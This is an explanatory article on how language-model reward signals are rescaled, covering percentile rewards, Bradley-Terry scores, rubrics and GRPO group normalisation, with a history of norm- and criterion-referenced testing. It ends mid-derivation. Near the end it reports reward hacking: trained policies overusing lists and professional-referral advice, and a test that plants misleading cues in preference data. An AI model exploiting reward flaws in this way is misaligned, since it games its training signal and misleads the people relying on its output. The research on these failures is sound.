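# Relative and absolute standards in reward signals for language model training

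## What makes a reward relative or absolute?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one fragment at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible continuations. Developers first train it to predict text from large collections of writing, then to answer questions and follow instructions well. Much of this later training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called a reward, and an algorithm makes high-reward answers more likely.

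Developers often rescale these numbers by comparing them with other scores before the algorithm uses them. One method replaces an answer's score with its percentile among another model's answers, much like grading on a curve. A model trained this way might learn fixed criteria of good behaviour, or it might learn only to outdo a comparison group whose level can change. Educational testers have worked on a similar problem for about a century, and some of their terms also apply to rewards.

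### The training loop

Researchers call the model under training the policy because it gives a probability distribution over answers for any prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's introductory book, describes the usual training loop. The training program takes a prompt from a dataset and samples one or more answers from the policy. A judge then scores each answer. The judge may be a program that checks a mathematical result, another language model, or a reward model, a network that predicts human preferences. The score before any rescaling is called the raw reward.

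Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue, and the policy can give only three answers. Answer A, that the sky reflects the sea, is wrong. It has probability 0.5 and a raw reward of 2. Answer B, that air scatters blue light more than red, has probability 0.4 and a raw reward of 5. Answer C adds an explanation of red sunsets to Answer B and has probability 0.1 and a raw reward of 6.

To turn these scores into changes in the policy, the algorithm computes an advantage for each sampled answer, a signed number that sets how far to raise or lower that answer's probability. A simple version subtracts the average raw reward that the policy currently earns on the prompt. Here the average is 0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.1 × 6 = 3.6, so the advantages are −1.6, 1.4 and 2.4. The update to the model's parameters θ then has the form

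$$\Delta\theta \propto A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where A is the advantage and the gradient is the direction of change that makes answer y to prompt x more likely. A negative advantage reverses that direction.

The average rises as the policy improves. Once it passes 5, answer B has a negative advantage, and the algorithm starts to push down an answer that it used to push up. This looks like a moving standard, but the goal of training has stayed the same, namely to earn as much raw reward as possible. Lambert gives the mathematical reason: subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the particular answer reduces the noise in the updates and leaves their expected value unchanged. (Dividing by the spread of the scores, as some group methods also do, needs separate treatment.)

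Most training on human preferences adds a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy away from a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. A coefficient β sets its strength. The policy that best trades reward against this cost has a known form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

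$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Each answer's reference probability is multiplied by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward, and Z(x) rescales the results to sum to one. The gaps between rewards therefore matter as well as their order. With β = 1, the one-point gap between B and C raises C from a quarter as likely as B to about two-thirds as likely. Lambert notes that the penalty has become less common in training on problems with checkable answers, where many developers turn it off.

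### Preference data and the missing zero

Where no automatic check exists, the raw reward often comes from human comparisons. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) asked people which of two summaries of a Reddit post was better, trained a reward model to predict their choices, and then trained a policy on the reward model's output. OpenAI used the same approach for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. Labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

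The usual way to turn such pairs into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a latent score r and that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

In the example, people should prefer C to B about 73 per cent of the time, since σ(1) ≈ 0.73, and B to A about 95 per cent of the time, since σ(3) ≈ 0.95. Rewards of 102, 105 and 106 give the same percentages, as do −4, −1 and 0, so no number of comparisons can show which set is right. The added constant can also differ between prompts, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the zero level "arbitrary for each prompt". If an answer about the sky scores 5 and an answer about tax law scores 3, the scores do not show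 which answer serves its user better or how likely either is to be correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore advises developers to add a separate calibration step before using such scores for safety gating, where a threshold decides what happens next.

The lack of a fixed zero point for rewards does no harm during training. Rafailov and colleagues state in two lemmas that adding to the rewards any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy under the KL penalty. In the formula for that policy, the added amount multiplies every answer's weight by the same factor, which the normalizing term Z(x) divides out.

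Comparing scores across prompts or reward models can mislead, because the scores may include different constants. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) studies ensembles, in which several reward models score the same answer and training uses, for instance, the lowest score. That score is meaningless if the models' constants differ, so the paper adds a term to each reward model's training that pulls the two rewards in each compared pair towards a sum of zero. InstructGPT's developers instead shifted all of the reward model's scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged zero. With either method, zero marks what is typical of a particular set of answers, which may be excellent or poor.

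The choice of answers for comparison can affect more than the zero point of the rewards. A theorem in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows that when human preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the best-fitting rewards depend on the distribution that supplied the answers. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all of those preferences, so the best fit is a compromise that gives more weight to the pairs that appear more often. In the summarisation project, the candidates came from the current policy, the initial policy, human-written summaries and various baselines, so that mixture had some influence on the scores wherever preferences departed from the Bradley-Terry model.

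### Norms and criteria

In a 1963 article in *American Psychologist*, the psychologist Robert Glaser drew the distinction between relative and absolute standards that testers still use. W. James Popham, who helped develop the idea, recounts its origin in ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014). During the Second World War, Glaser tested bomber-crew trainees by comparing each one with earlier trainees, the norm group. This suited the aim of filling a limited number of places with the best candidates. In the late 1950s, Glaser turned to programmed instruction, in which authors revised their teaching materials until nearly every student succeeded. A student's rank provides very little information when almost everyone scores near the top.

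A norm-referenced interpretation places a score within a population. A criterion-referenced interpretation relates it to a defined domain of skill or knowledge, regardless of what other people have achieved. Popham gives the example of a spelling test that samples 250 difficult words. Under a criterion-referenced interpretation, a student who spells 90 per cent correctly has mastered about 90 per cent of the domain. The same result might be at the 98th, 78th or 30th percentile, depending on the norm group. *Standards and Criteria* (Glass, 1976) quotes Glaser's original formulation, in which achievement lies on a continuum from no proficiency to perfect performance and the score describes what a student can do, "independent of reference to the performance of others".

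In the spelling example the criterion is the set of 250 words. Many people take it to be the cut score, the point that separates pass from fail, but a rule that 90 per cent counts as proficient is a separate decision, which a school may or may not make. Glass traces how the two became confused. Glaser had borrowed "criterion" from older psychometrics, where it meant the scale of real behaviour that a test should predict, such as a cashier's speed and accuracy at the till. In 1962 Robert Mager's widely read manual on instructional objectives urged teachers to specify a minimum acceptable performance. Popham and T. R. Husek then merged the two vocabularies in a much-cited 1969 paper, which explained "criterion" as "performance standard". By 1976, four of the five papers at a conference session on criterion-referenced testing dealt mainly with cut scores. Popham concedes in his ASCD article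 that the 1969 paper took no clear stance, and adds that Glaser's own essay had used the word in both senses. By the end of the 1970s most specialists had settled on the domain as the meaning of "criterion".

A reward can be criterion-referenced without having a pass mark, as long as it gives more credit when an answer meets more of the stated requirements. Norm-referenced scales can also have pass marks, as when an employer accepts only the top tenth of applicants.

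Popham also insists that "norm-referenced" and "criterion-referenced" describe interpretations of test scores, not the tests themselves. A school district can build a mathematics test to measure mastery of three skills and, some years later, compile tables that convert the same scores into percentiles. A teacher can then interpret a score either way. A training algorithm receives a single number and acts on it, so whoever rescales the reward has already chosen the interpretation.

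### Three choices behind one phrase

Calling a reward relative or absolute conflates three design decisions: how many answers the judge receives, whether the scale refers to a population or a domain, and whether that population or domain stays fixed during training.

The number of answers is the most visible of these and the least informative about the standard. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) trained a model with two simple kinds of judge. One rated each answer alone from 1 to 10. The other used the same scale but first compared the answer with a reference answer by an expert or a stronger model. The second judge makes a comparison, but a good reference answer can serve as a statement of what a correct reply contains, and matching it is then a criterion in Glaser's sense. Conversely, Lambert explains that Bradley-Terry reward models score one answer at a time but learn from pairs. He contrasts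 them with outcome reward models, which learn from answers labeled correct or incorrect and so can estimate the probability that a single answer is right.

A reward can also start from single answers, judged against a domain, and end up norm-referenced. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), a judge decides whether each answer matches a known correct one. The training program then subtracts the current batch's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose the judge gives a correct answer 1 and a wrong one 0. If a fifth of the batch is correct, a correct answer ends up with (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = 2 and a wrong one with −0.5. If four-fifths are correct, a correct answer ends up with 0.5 and a wrong one with −2. The judge's criterion is the same in both cases, but the reward that reaches the algorithm depends on the other answers in the batch, which change from one batch to the next.

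A population-based scale can also stay fixed. *Dream2Reward* (2026), a study of robotic manipulation, standardises rewards with a mean and standard deviation that the researchers estimate once, before policy training, and then freeze. The units still come from a population, but a given raw reward converts to the same number throughout policy training.

Scales that refer to a domain usually take the form of a rubric, a written list of criteria by which a judge scores an answer. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) describes the typical content: required facts, reasoning steps, limits on the output, and errors to avoid, with a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion that the training program combines into one reward. Such a rubric can supply the zero that preference data lack. In *MetaRubric* (2026), each criterion k has a weight $w_k$, a degree of fulfilment $\rho_k$, and a reference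 value $b_k$, which records whether the requirement counts as fulfilled when the thing the judge looks for is absent. For required content $b_k$ is 0. For an error to avoid it is 1, because an answer without the error has met the requirement. The normalised score is

$$\frac{\sum_k w_k(\rho_k - b_k)}{\sum_k w_k(1 - b_k)}$$

Suppose a rubric for the sky question gives weight 3 to the scattering of blue light, weight 2 to the colour of sunsets, and weight 1 to avoiding the claim that the sky reflects the sea. Answer C then scores 5/5 = 1, answer B scores 3/5 = 0.6, and answer A scores −1/5 = −0.2, before clipping and the method's other final adjustments. An answer that contains neither the required content nor the error scores zero. These scores depend on the weights but not on how often the policy gives each answer. If the weights change during training, the zero and the maximum change with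 them, and a domain can change too.

Naming a domain also doesn't settle how demanding the scale will be. Glass cites two items from the Stanford Reading Test that cover the same narrow objective, recognising a vowel followed by "r" when it is spelt "ir". In the norm population of second-grade pupils, 56 per cent picked out "firm" and 88 per cent picked out "girl". Eight correct answers out of ten would therefore show more skill on a test full of items like "firm" than on one full of items like "girl". Rubric writers face the same difficulty with every criterion.

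Calculations applied after scoring can also undo a rubric's absolute standard. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a judge that gives no, partial or full credit on some criteria and a graded similarity score on others. The paper warns that normalising scores within a group of answers could, by itself, give full credit to the least bad answer even when every answer in the group fails an essential criterion.

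### Percentile rewards for the three answers

The percentile reward of an answer is the share of a reference population that it beats, with ties counted as half. If Y is an answer drawn at random from that population, the definition reads

$$q(x,y) = P\big(r(x,Y) < r(x,y)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(r(x,Y) = r(x,y)\big)$$

Suppose the reference population is the initial policy's answers to the question about the sky, of which 50% are A, 40% are B and 10% are C, and a tie counts as half a win. Answer A beats nothing and ties with the A answers, so it scores 0.5/2 = 0.25. Answer B beats the A answers and ties with the B answers, so it scores 0.5 + 0.4/2 = 0.70. Answer C beats the A and B answers and ties with the C answers, so it scores 0.9 + 0.1/2 = 0.95.

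| Answer | Initial probability | Raw reward | Percentile reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.4 | 5 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.1 | 6 | 0.95 |

Both scales put the answers in the same order but space them differently. The raw gap between A and B is three times the gap between B and C, while the percentile gap is 1.8 times as large. If C's raw reward were 600, its percentile would still be 0.95, because percentiles depend only on the order of the raw rewards. Adding a constant to all three raw rewards also leaves the percentiles unchanged, so a percentile scale avoids the arbitrary zero of the Bradley-Terry model by taking its reference points from a population.

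These percentile rewards stay the same as long as the comparison group does. Suppose a developer switches to a stronger reference model, which gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The percentile rewards become 0.05, 0.30 and 0.75. Answer B is still correct and its raw reward is still 5, but its percentile has dropped from 0.70 to 0.30 because half of the comparison group now gives the fuller answer, C.

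## What does a model optimise when rewards become percentiles of a fixed population?

A percentile reward needs a reference population for every training prompt. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) builds this population before training by drawing K answers to each prompt from a frozen reference model, scoring them with the reward model and storing the sorted scores. During training, the reward model scores each new answer from the policy. The estimated percentile reward is the fraction of the K stored scores that the new score beats, with a tie counting as half a win. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises this reward minus the usual KL penalty.

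The stored scores don't change as the policy improves, so the standard is fixed. The reference model's scores on each prompt determine how high that standard is.

### The average percentile is a win rate

Suppose the policy π gives answer y to a prompt and the frozen reference model gives answer Y. Averaging the percentile reward q(x, y) over the policy's answers gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[q(x,y)\big] = P\big(r(x,y) > r(x,Y)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(r(x,y) = r(x,Y)\big)$$

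which is the policy's win rate against the reference model, with the reward model as judge. In the example about the sky, the initial policy scores 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.5, as any model must against itself. A policy that always gave answer C would score 0.95.

Training therefore maximises the win rate minus β times the KL divergence, which is the average over the policy's own answers of log(π/π_ref). With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty holds for any reward, so the percentile can take the place of the raw reward:

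$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{q(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

With β = 0.1, the three answers about the sky end up as follows.

| Answer | Reference probability | Percentile reward | Weight exp(q/β) | Trained probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 12 | 0.003 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.70 | 1,097 | 0.246 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.95 | 13,360 | 0.750 |

The trained policy wins 89 per cent of comparisons with the reference model, at a KL divergence of 1.38 nats.

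If the raw rewards were −8, −5 and −4 instead of 2, 5 and 6, their order would be the same, so the percentiles and the rest of the table would be too. This is correct if the scores come from a Bradley-Terry reward model, because their zero point is arbitrary. But if they come from a judge who gives negative scores to harmful answers, all three answers are now harmful, and training still moves three-quarters of the probability to C.

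This change would not affect training on the raw rewards either, because a constant cancels there too. Rescaling the raw rewards, however, affects training on them but not training on percentiles. With β = 1, doubling the raw rewards to 4, 10 and 12 takes C from two-thirds as likely as B to almost twice as likely, while the percentiles stay the same. Balashankar and colleagues prove that the percentiles stay the same under any strictly increasing function of the raw reward, so two reward models that rank all answers in the same order lead to the same trained policy, even if the gaps between their scores differ.

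### One result for every prompt

A real model can give a vast number of answers to a prompt, and ties between their scores are rare. In the limit with no ties, the percentiles of the reference model's own answers spread evenly between 0 and 1. This follows from the definition: 30 per cent of the answers lie below the 30th percentile, and so on up the scale. The trained policy's answers then have the density

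$$p^*(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}, \qquad 0 \le u \le 1$$

over percentiles u. Its mean is the win rate, and the KL divergence follows from it:

$$W = \frac{1}{1-e^{-1/\beta}} - \beta, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \frac{W}{\beta} - \log\!\big[\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)\big]$$

For β = 0.1, the win rate is 0.90 and the KL divergence is 1.30 nats. Half of the trained policy's answers fall above the 93rd percentile of answers before training. The best answers become about ten times as likely as before, and a median answer becomes about fifteen times rarer. For small β, the win rate is approximately 1 − β and the KL divergence is approximately log(1/β) − 1.

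Neither formula contains the prompt, the reference model or the reward model. Balashankar and colleagues use this property to choose settings on a toy model and transfer them to real ones. The optimum also treats all prompts alike as a result. If the reference model always replies well to one prompt and dangerously to another, the trained policy will win 90 per cent of comparisons on both, after moving 1.30 nats on each. This may mean polishing the style of correct answers on the first prompt and choosing the least dangerous of the dangerous answers on the second.

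The choice of fixed population also matters. Suppose the KL penalty still refers to the initial policy, but the percentiles come from the stronger reference model in the earlier example, which put B at 0.30 and C at 0.75. The gap between B and C grows from 0.25 to 0.45, and with β = 0.1 the trained policy gives B 4 per cent of the time instead of 25, even though the raw rewards and the order of the answers are unchanged.

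### Ceiling and sampling error

Any answer that beats every stored sample scores 1, however good it is. With 100 samples, an answer at the true 99th percentile has a 37 per cent chance of beating them all, and one at the 99.9th percentile has a 90 per cent chance, so the reward hardly separates the two.

How much this matters depends on β. At β = 0.1, the best policy places about a tenth of its answers above the reference model's 99th percentile. At β = 0.01, it places 63 per cent of them there. On average, only one of the 100 stored samples falls in that region. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, acknowledge that their percentile method, QRPO, loses information once the policy far exceeds the reference model. They suggest training in rounds and updating the reference model between them, which would mean the population is no longer fixed.

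Below the ceiling, the estimate still has sampling error. Balashankar and colleagues bound the largest error across all possible answers to a prompt: with probability 1 − δ it is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2K}}$$

For K = 100 and δ = 0.05 this is 0.136. The error for a single answer is usually smaller. For example, the standard error is 0.03 at a true percentile of 0.9. The exponential magnifies these errors. An overestimate of 0.03 raises an answer's weight by 35 per cent at β = 0.1 and multiplies it by 20 at β = 0.01. These errors distort the spacing of the rewards but never reverse their order, because the program ranks every answer to a prompt against the same stored scores.

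### Results on dialogue and summaries

In the main *InfAlign* experiments, the policy and the reward model were both versions of PaLM-2 S, a Google language model. The tasks were helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and summaries of Reddit posts. The experiments used K = 100 and β between 0.01 and 0.09. A larger model, PaLM-2 M, was used to judge the results. Its judgements matched human preferences in 76 to 78 per cent of cases, about as often as human raters agree with each other.

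At equal KL divergence, percentile rewards gave higher win rates than the raw rewards and three other methods on both dialogue tasks, and matched the best of them on summaries. On helpful dialogue, the policy's average raw score from the judge was also higher, although training never used that scale. Balashankar and colleagues report this average only for that task. Scoring the reference answers took about 29 per cent of total training time.

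The work mainly aimed to prepare models for procedures that select among several answers. In Best-of-N, the system generates N answers and returns the one with the highest reward. In Worst-of-N, an attacker asks N times and uses the most harmful reply. For each procedure, the researchers applied a further increasing function to the percentile u before training. For Best-of-4 they used exp(10u), which makes the gap between B and C eleven times the gap between A and B. For Worst-of-4 they used −exp(−10u), which makes the gap between A and B almost a hundred times the gap between B and C. Both functions keep the answers in the same order, but the first gives extra reward to excellent answers, while the second mostly penalises bad ones. Training with these functions beat the best competing method by up to 3 per cent on helpfulness, 8 per cent on summaries and 5 per cent on harmlessness.

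An appendix compares the method with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each answer against the policy's other answers to the same prompt. With 100 answers per prompt, the two methods had similar ordinary win rates, and the percentile method did better on Best-of-4. The comparison held the source of GRPO's groups fixed and ran only one round of its outer loop, so it provides little evidence about groups that improve along with the policy.

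Another appendix addresses reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward. Balashankar and colleagues introduced a misleading cue into the preference data by adding "Sure" to the start of preferred helpful answers and a stock refusal to the start of preferred harmless ones. They then tested reward models on pairs in which the dispreferred answer contained the added phrase. Calibrated reward models kept more of their accuracy than uncalibrated ones.

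The percentiles themselves probably don't explain this result. An exact percentile preserves the order of any two answers to the same prompt, so rescaling alone can't change how often a reward model picks the right one. The calibrated models presumably differed in some other way, such as their training. The test also covered only the reward models, so it doesn't show whether a policy trained on percentiles exploits fewer flaws.

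### A pass mark at the 77th percentile

QRPO uses the same optimum in a different kind of training. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = q(x,y) - \beta \log Z$$

If Z is known, a program can fit the policy to this equation using existing answers, one at a time. With raw rewards, Z is very hard to estimate because rare answers with high rewards dominate it. For normally distributed rewards and β = 0.1, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. With percentiles, Z equals β(exp(1/β) − 1) for every prompt.

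The term β log Z also works as a pass mark. When training starts, the policy equals the reference model, and an update raises an answer's probability only if its percentile exceeds this value. The pass mark is 0.77 at β = 0.1 and 0.95 at β = 0.01. It is a norm-referenced cut score, set without judging the quality of the answers near it. In the example about the sky, the pass mark is 0.75, so B, a correct answer with a percentile of 0.70, becomes less likely. With a stronger KL penalty of β = 0.5, B's probability would instead rise from 0.40 to 0.52.

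The experiments compared QRPO with three other methods. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and SimPO learn only which of two answers is better, while REBEL learns the difference between their raw rewards. The experiments trained 225 models with each method, across two starting models (Llama 8B and Mistral 7B) and two sets of chat prompts (Magpie-Air and UltraFeedback). The chat experiments all used the reward model ArmoRM. The first four columns below give length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The last column gives the average share of test cases that the Llama model's programs passed on LeetCode problems. All figures are percentages.

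| Method | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.1 | 18.1 | 27.6 | 27.2 | 20.9 |
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 | 30.2 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 22.3 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 | 26.1 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 32.7 |

In the LeetCode experiment, the raw reward was the share of test cases passed, an absolute score. Training used only each program's rank against the reference model's programs, but the share of test cases passed still rose from 21 to 33 per cent. Rewards based on a fixed population can therefore improve performance on an absolute measure.

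Matrenok and colleagues count a tie as a full win, which probably helped, because a program that passes every test then always scores 1. If a tie counted as half a win and half of the reference programs also passed every test, it would score only 0.75.

The best QRPO chat models used small populations, with one reference answer per prompt on Magpie-Air and three on UltraFeedback. With one reference answer, the "percentile" only shows whether the new answer did at least as well as that one. Magpie-Air's training answers came from a stronger model, and most would also have ranked near the top of any larger sample. But when the training answers came from the reference model itself, a larger reference sample improved the results.

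Matrenok and colleagues also looked for length bias, the tendency of preference-trained models to favour long answers. For the best Llama models trained on Magpie-Air, they compared each answer's length with the reward implied by the trained policy's probabilities. The two rose together under DPO and SimPO but not under QRPO or REBEL. REBEL uses no percentiles, so the difference comes from keeping the reward model's scores instead of reducing them to preferences. The developers of that reward model, ArmoRM, had trained it to resist length bias. On UltraFeedback, correcting for length lowered the win rate of QRPO's Llama model from 65.6 to 49.8 per cent, which suggests that many of its wins there still came from longer answers.

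### Keeping distances below a threshold

Percentiles discard all distances between raw rewards. A year earlier, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, had proposed a transform that discards distances mainly among good answers:

$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ is the reward of an answer that counts as good enough for the prompt. Well below that level, the transformed reward falls one for one with the raw reward. Above it, the transformed reward levels off towards zero. Suppose one answer beats the reference answer 99 per cent of the time and another does so 99.9 per cent of the time. With a penalty strength of 1, training on raw rewards multiplies the probability of the second answer relative to the first by about 10, while training on transformed rewards multiplies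 it by only 1.01.

For helpfulness, the threshold was the 85th percentile of the initial model's rewards, estimated from 64 sampled answers per prompt. For harmlessness, it was based on stock refusals such as "I can't answer that". Only the helpfulness threshold comes from a population, since the refusals stay the same whatever the initial model can do.

In the example about the sky, the 85th percentile falls on answer B, and the transformed rewards of A, B and C are −3.05, −0.69 and −0.31. If C's raw reward were 600, its transformed reward would only rise to 0. If A's raw reward were −600, its transformed reward would fall to about −605, while its percentile would stay at 0.25. The transformed reward therefore reflects how bad a bad answer is, which a percentile can't do even for a rare, severe failure.

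The transform needs both the threshold and the log-sigmoid function. Subtracting the threshold alone made no difference to training, because the threshold is the same for every response to a prompt and cancels out. Applying the log-sigmoid with a threshold of 0 on every prompt gave worse results than the raw rewards, as one would expect, since the scores have no fixed zero.

With both parts in place, models trained on the transformed rewards beat those trained on raw rewards at every level of KL divergence, according to two judges. They also less often formatted answers as lists or advised users to consult a professional, two behaviours that the reward models scored too highly. Wang and colleagues observed these behaviours in trained policies, so their evidence on reward hacking is more direct than the evidence from the test with planted phrases.

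### The case for win rate

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that win rate is the right target whenever comparisons are the only data. They set two conditions for an evaluation of a model to respect the data. First, for a single prompt, answer and opposing answer, the evaluation must rise with the probability that people prefer the answer to its opponent. Second, prompts, answers and opponents must count in proportion to how often they occur. If a model gives one kind of answer 30 per cent of the time, that kind must have 30 per cent of the weight in its score.

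They prove that only one family of evaluations meets both conditions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\Big[h\big(P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where h is any strictly increasing function and $y_0$ comes from an opponent that the evaluator chooses. If h leaves the probability unchanged, the result is the ordinary win rate.

The theorem leaves open the choice of opponent and the choice of h. With the ordinary win rate, a rise from 50 to 60 per cent counts as much as a rise from 89 to 99 per cent. With the log-odds as h, the second rise counts about six times as much, and under the Bradley-Terry model the evaluation becomes the average raw reward, up to a constant. Percentiles and raw rewards both belong to the theorem's family, though they give different weight to the same rise in win rate. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer percentiles over raw rewards.

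The percentile reward also counts a slightly higher score as a full win, as if the judge were very decisive. In the example about the sky, C beats B every time, although the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people would prefer C only 73 per cent of the time. If each comparison counted as its predicted probability rather than as a full win or loss, A, B and C would score 0.27, 0.70 and 0.83 instead of 0.25, 0.70 and 0.95, and the gap between B and C would shrink by about half.

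Zhang and Ranganath show that, under the Bradley-Terry model and without a KL penalty, every choice of h has the same optimum, a policy that beats every opponent as often as possible. This policy gives the highest-scoring answer, whichever population supplied the percentiles. The population affects the outcome only when something prevents the model from always giving that answer, such as a KL penalty, unfinished training, or parameters shared across many prompts.

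Real training may also stop far from the optimum. The two researchers trained Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, with three versions of h and four values of β. No version of h was consistently best. With the ordinary win rate as the objective and direct access to the judge's preferences, the trained model won 66 per cent of comparisons on OpenAssistant, a set of assistant conversations, at β = 0.1. It won only 52 per cent at β = 0.001, although a weaker penalty should allow more wins. How far an algorithm reduced its training loss predicted the win rate better than h or β did. The worked figure of 0.90 therefore describes the ideal solution, and a real training run may not reach it.

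### Strength of preference

The main objection to using percentiles as rewards is that a ranking doesn't record how much better one answer is than another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) formalises this objection as a theorem. Suppose one model gives the better answer to a medical question and another gives the better answer to a question of style. Two developers agree on which answer is better in each case, but one cares more about the medical question and the other cares more about style. Their comparison data are identical, but they prefer different models. An algorithm that receives only the comparisons must choose the same model for both developers, so one of them doesn't get the model they prefer.

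This is consistent with Zhang and Ranganath's theorem, which concerns what follows from preference data alone, but it shows a drawback of their second condition. If each prompt counts only by its frequency, a dangerous medical error weighs no more than a clumsy phrase in an equally common prompt. A developer could add more medical prompts to the training set, but the reason for doing so would have to come from outside the comparisons.

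The same objection applies to percentile rewards even when the raw rewards measure strength of preference, because ranking removes that information. The optimum has the same win rate and the same KL divergence on every prompt, regardless of the stakes. In practice, improving the model on one prompt can also make it worse on another, because all prompts share the model's parameters. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run and found that 27 per cent ended with a higher loss than they started with, although the average loss fell.

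As a remedy, they propose cardinal feedback, meaning judgements of how much better one answer is than another. They asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, and collected over 25,000 judgements. The labellers reported that each judgement took about 6 to 10 per cent longer than a simple choice. No money changed hands, so the stated amounts may differ from what people would really pay.

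Whitfill and Slocum then compared DPO with a cardinal version that fits the stated amounts. In one experiment, labellers could judge whole models because the two candidates differed on only three prompts. The cardinal version chose the labeller's preferred model in 90 per cent of 401 cases, against 83 per cent for DPO. In a full training run, the two methods ranked held-out pairs correctly about equally often (51.6 and 51.1 per cent). When each pair was weighted by the stated amount, the cardinal version led by 56.7 to 52.8 per cent. On pairs that differed mainly in style, DPO led by 66.7 to 55.6 per cent. The cardinal version had prioritised large improvements over small ones, as its designers intended. The margins are modest and come from a single dataset.

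Differences between users raise a related problem. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies a population in which each user has their own utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers according to a Bradley-Terry model. It defines a training method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion much below b/2, where b measures how reliably users choose the answer they value more. At b = 5, a user picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 more than 99 per cent of the time. Even the best method can end up with only about 40 per cent of the achievable utility, because a nearly certain choice no longer shows how strong the preference is.

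The method that reaches this bound is a game in which the opponent is also optimised to win. A fixed opponent gives a weaker guarantee. Without a KL constraint, reward-model training picks the answer with the highest win rate against the sampled alternatives, which are a fixed population. Gölz and colleagues show that the worst-case distortion of this training is at least about b, twice the best possible.

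A developer who wants to keep percentile rewards can still account for the stakes of each prompt by multiplying its reward by a weight. Doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β for that prompt. If β starts at 0.1, this doubling raises the ideal win rate from 0.90 to 0.95 and the KL divergence from 1.30 to 2.00 nats. The weights can't be derived from the rankings, so someone has to judge how much each prompt matters, for example by asking people what an improvement would be worth to them.

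## Does comparing answers within a group change what is learned?

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, needs no stored reference answers, because it compares the current policy's answers with one another. For each prompt, the program samples a group of G answers, often eight or sixteen, and gives answer i the advantage

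$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{s}$$

where $R_i$ is the answer's raw reward, $\bar R$ is the group's mean reward and s is its standard deviation. The method remains in wide use. Li, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, applied this formula to groups of eight programs, each of which earned 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise.

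Subtracting the mean leaves the goal of training unchanged, but dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts. The formula looks like grading on a curve because both the mean and the standard deviation change as the policy improves.

### Subtracting the mean

Suppose the program subtracts a number b from every reward on a prompt, and b does not depend on which answer the policy happens to sample. The subtraction then changes the average update by −b times the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, which is zero:

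$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

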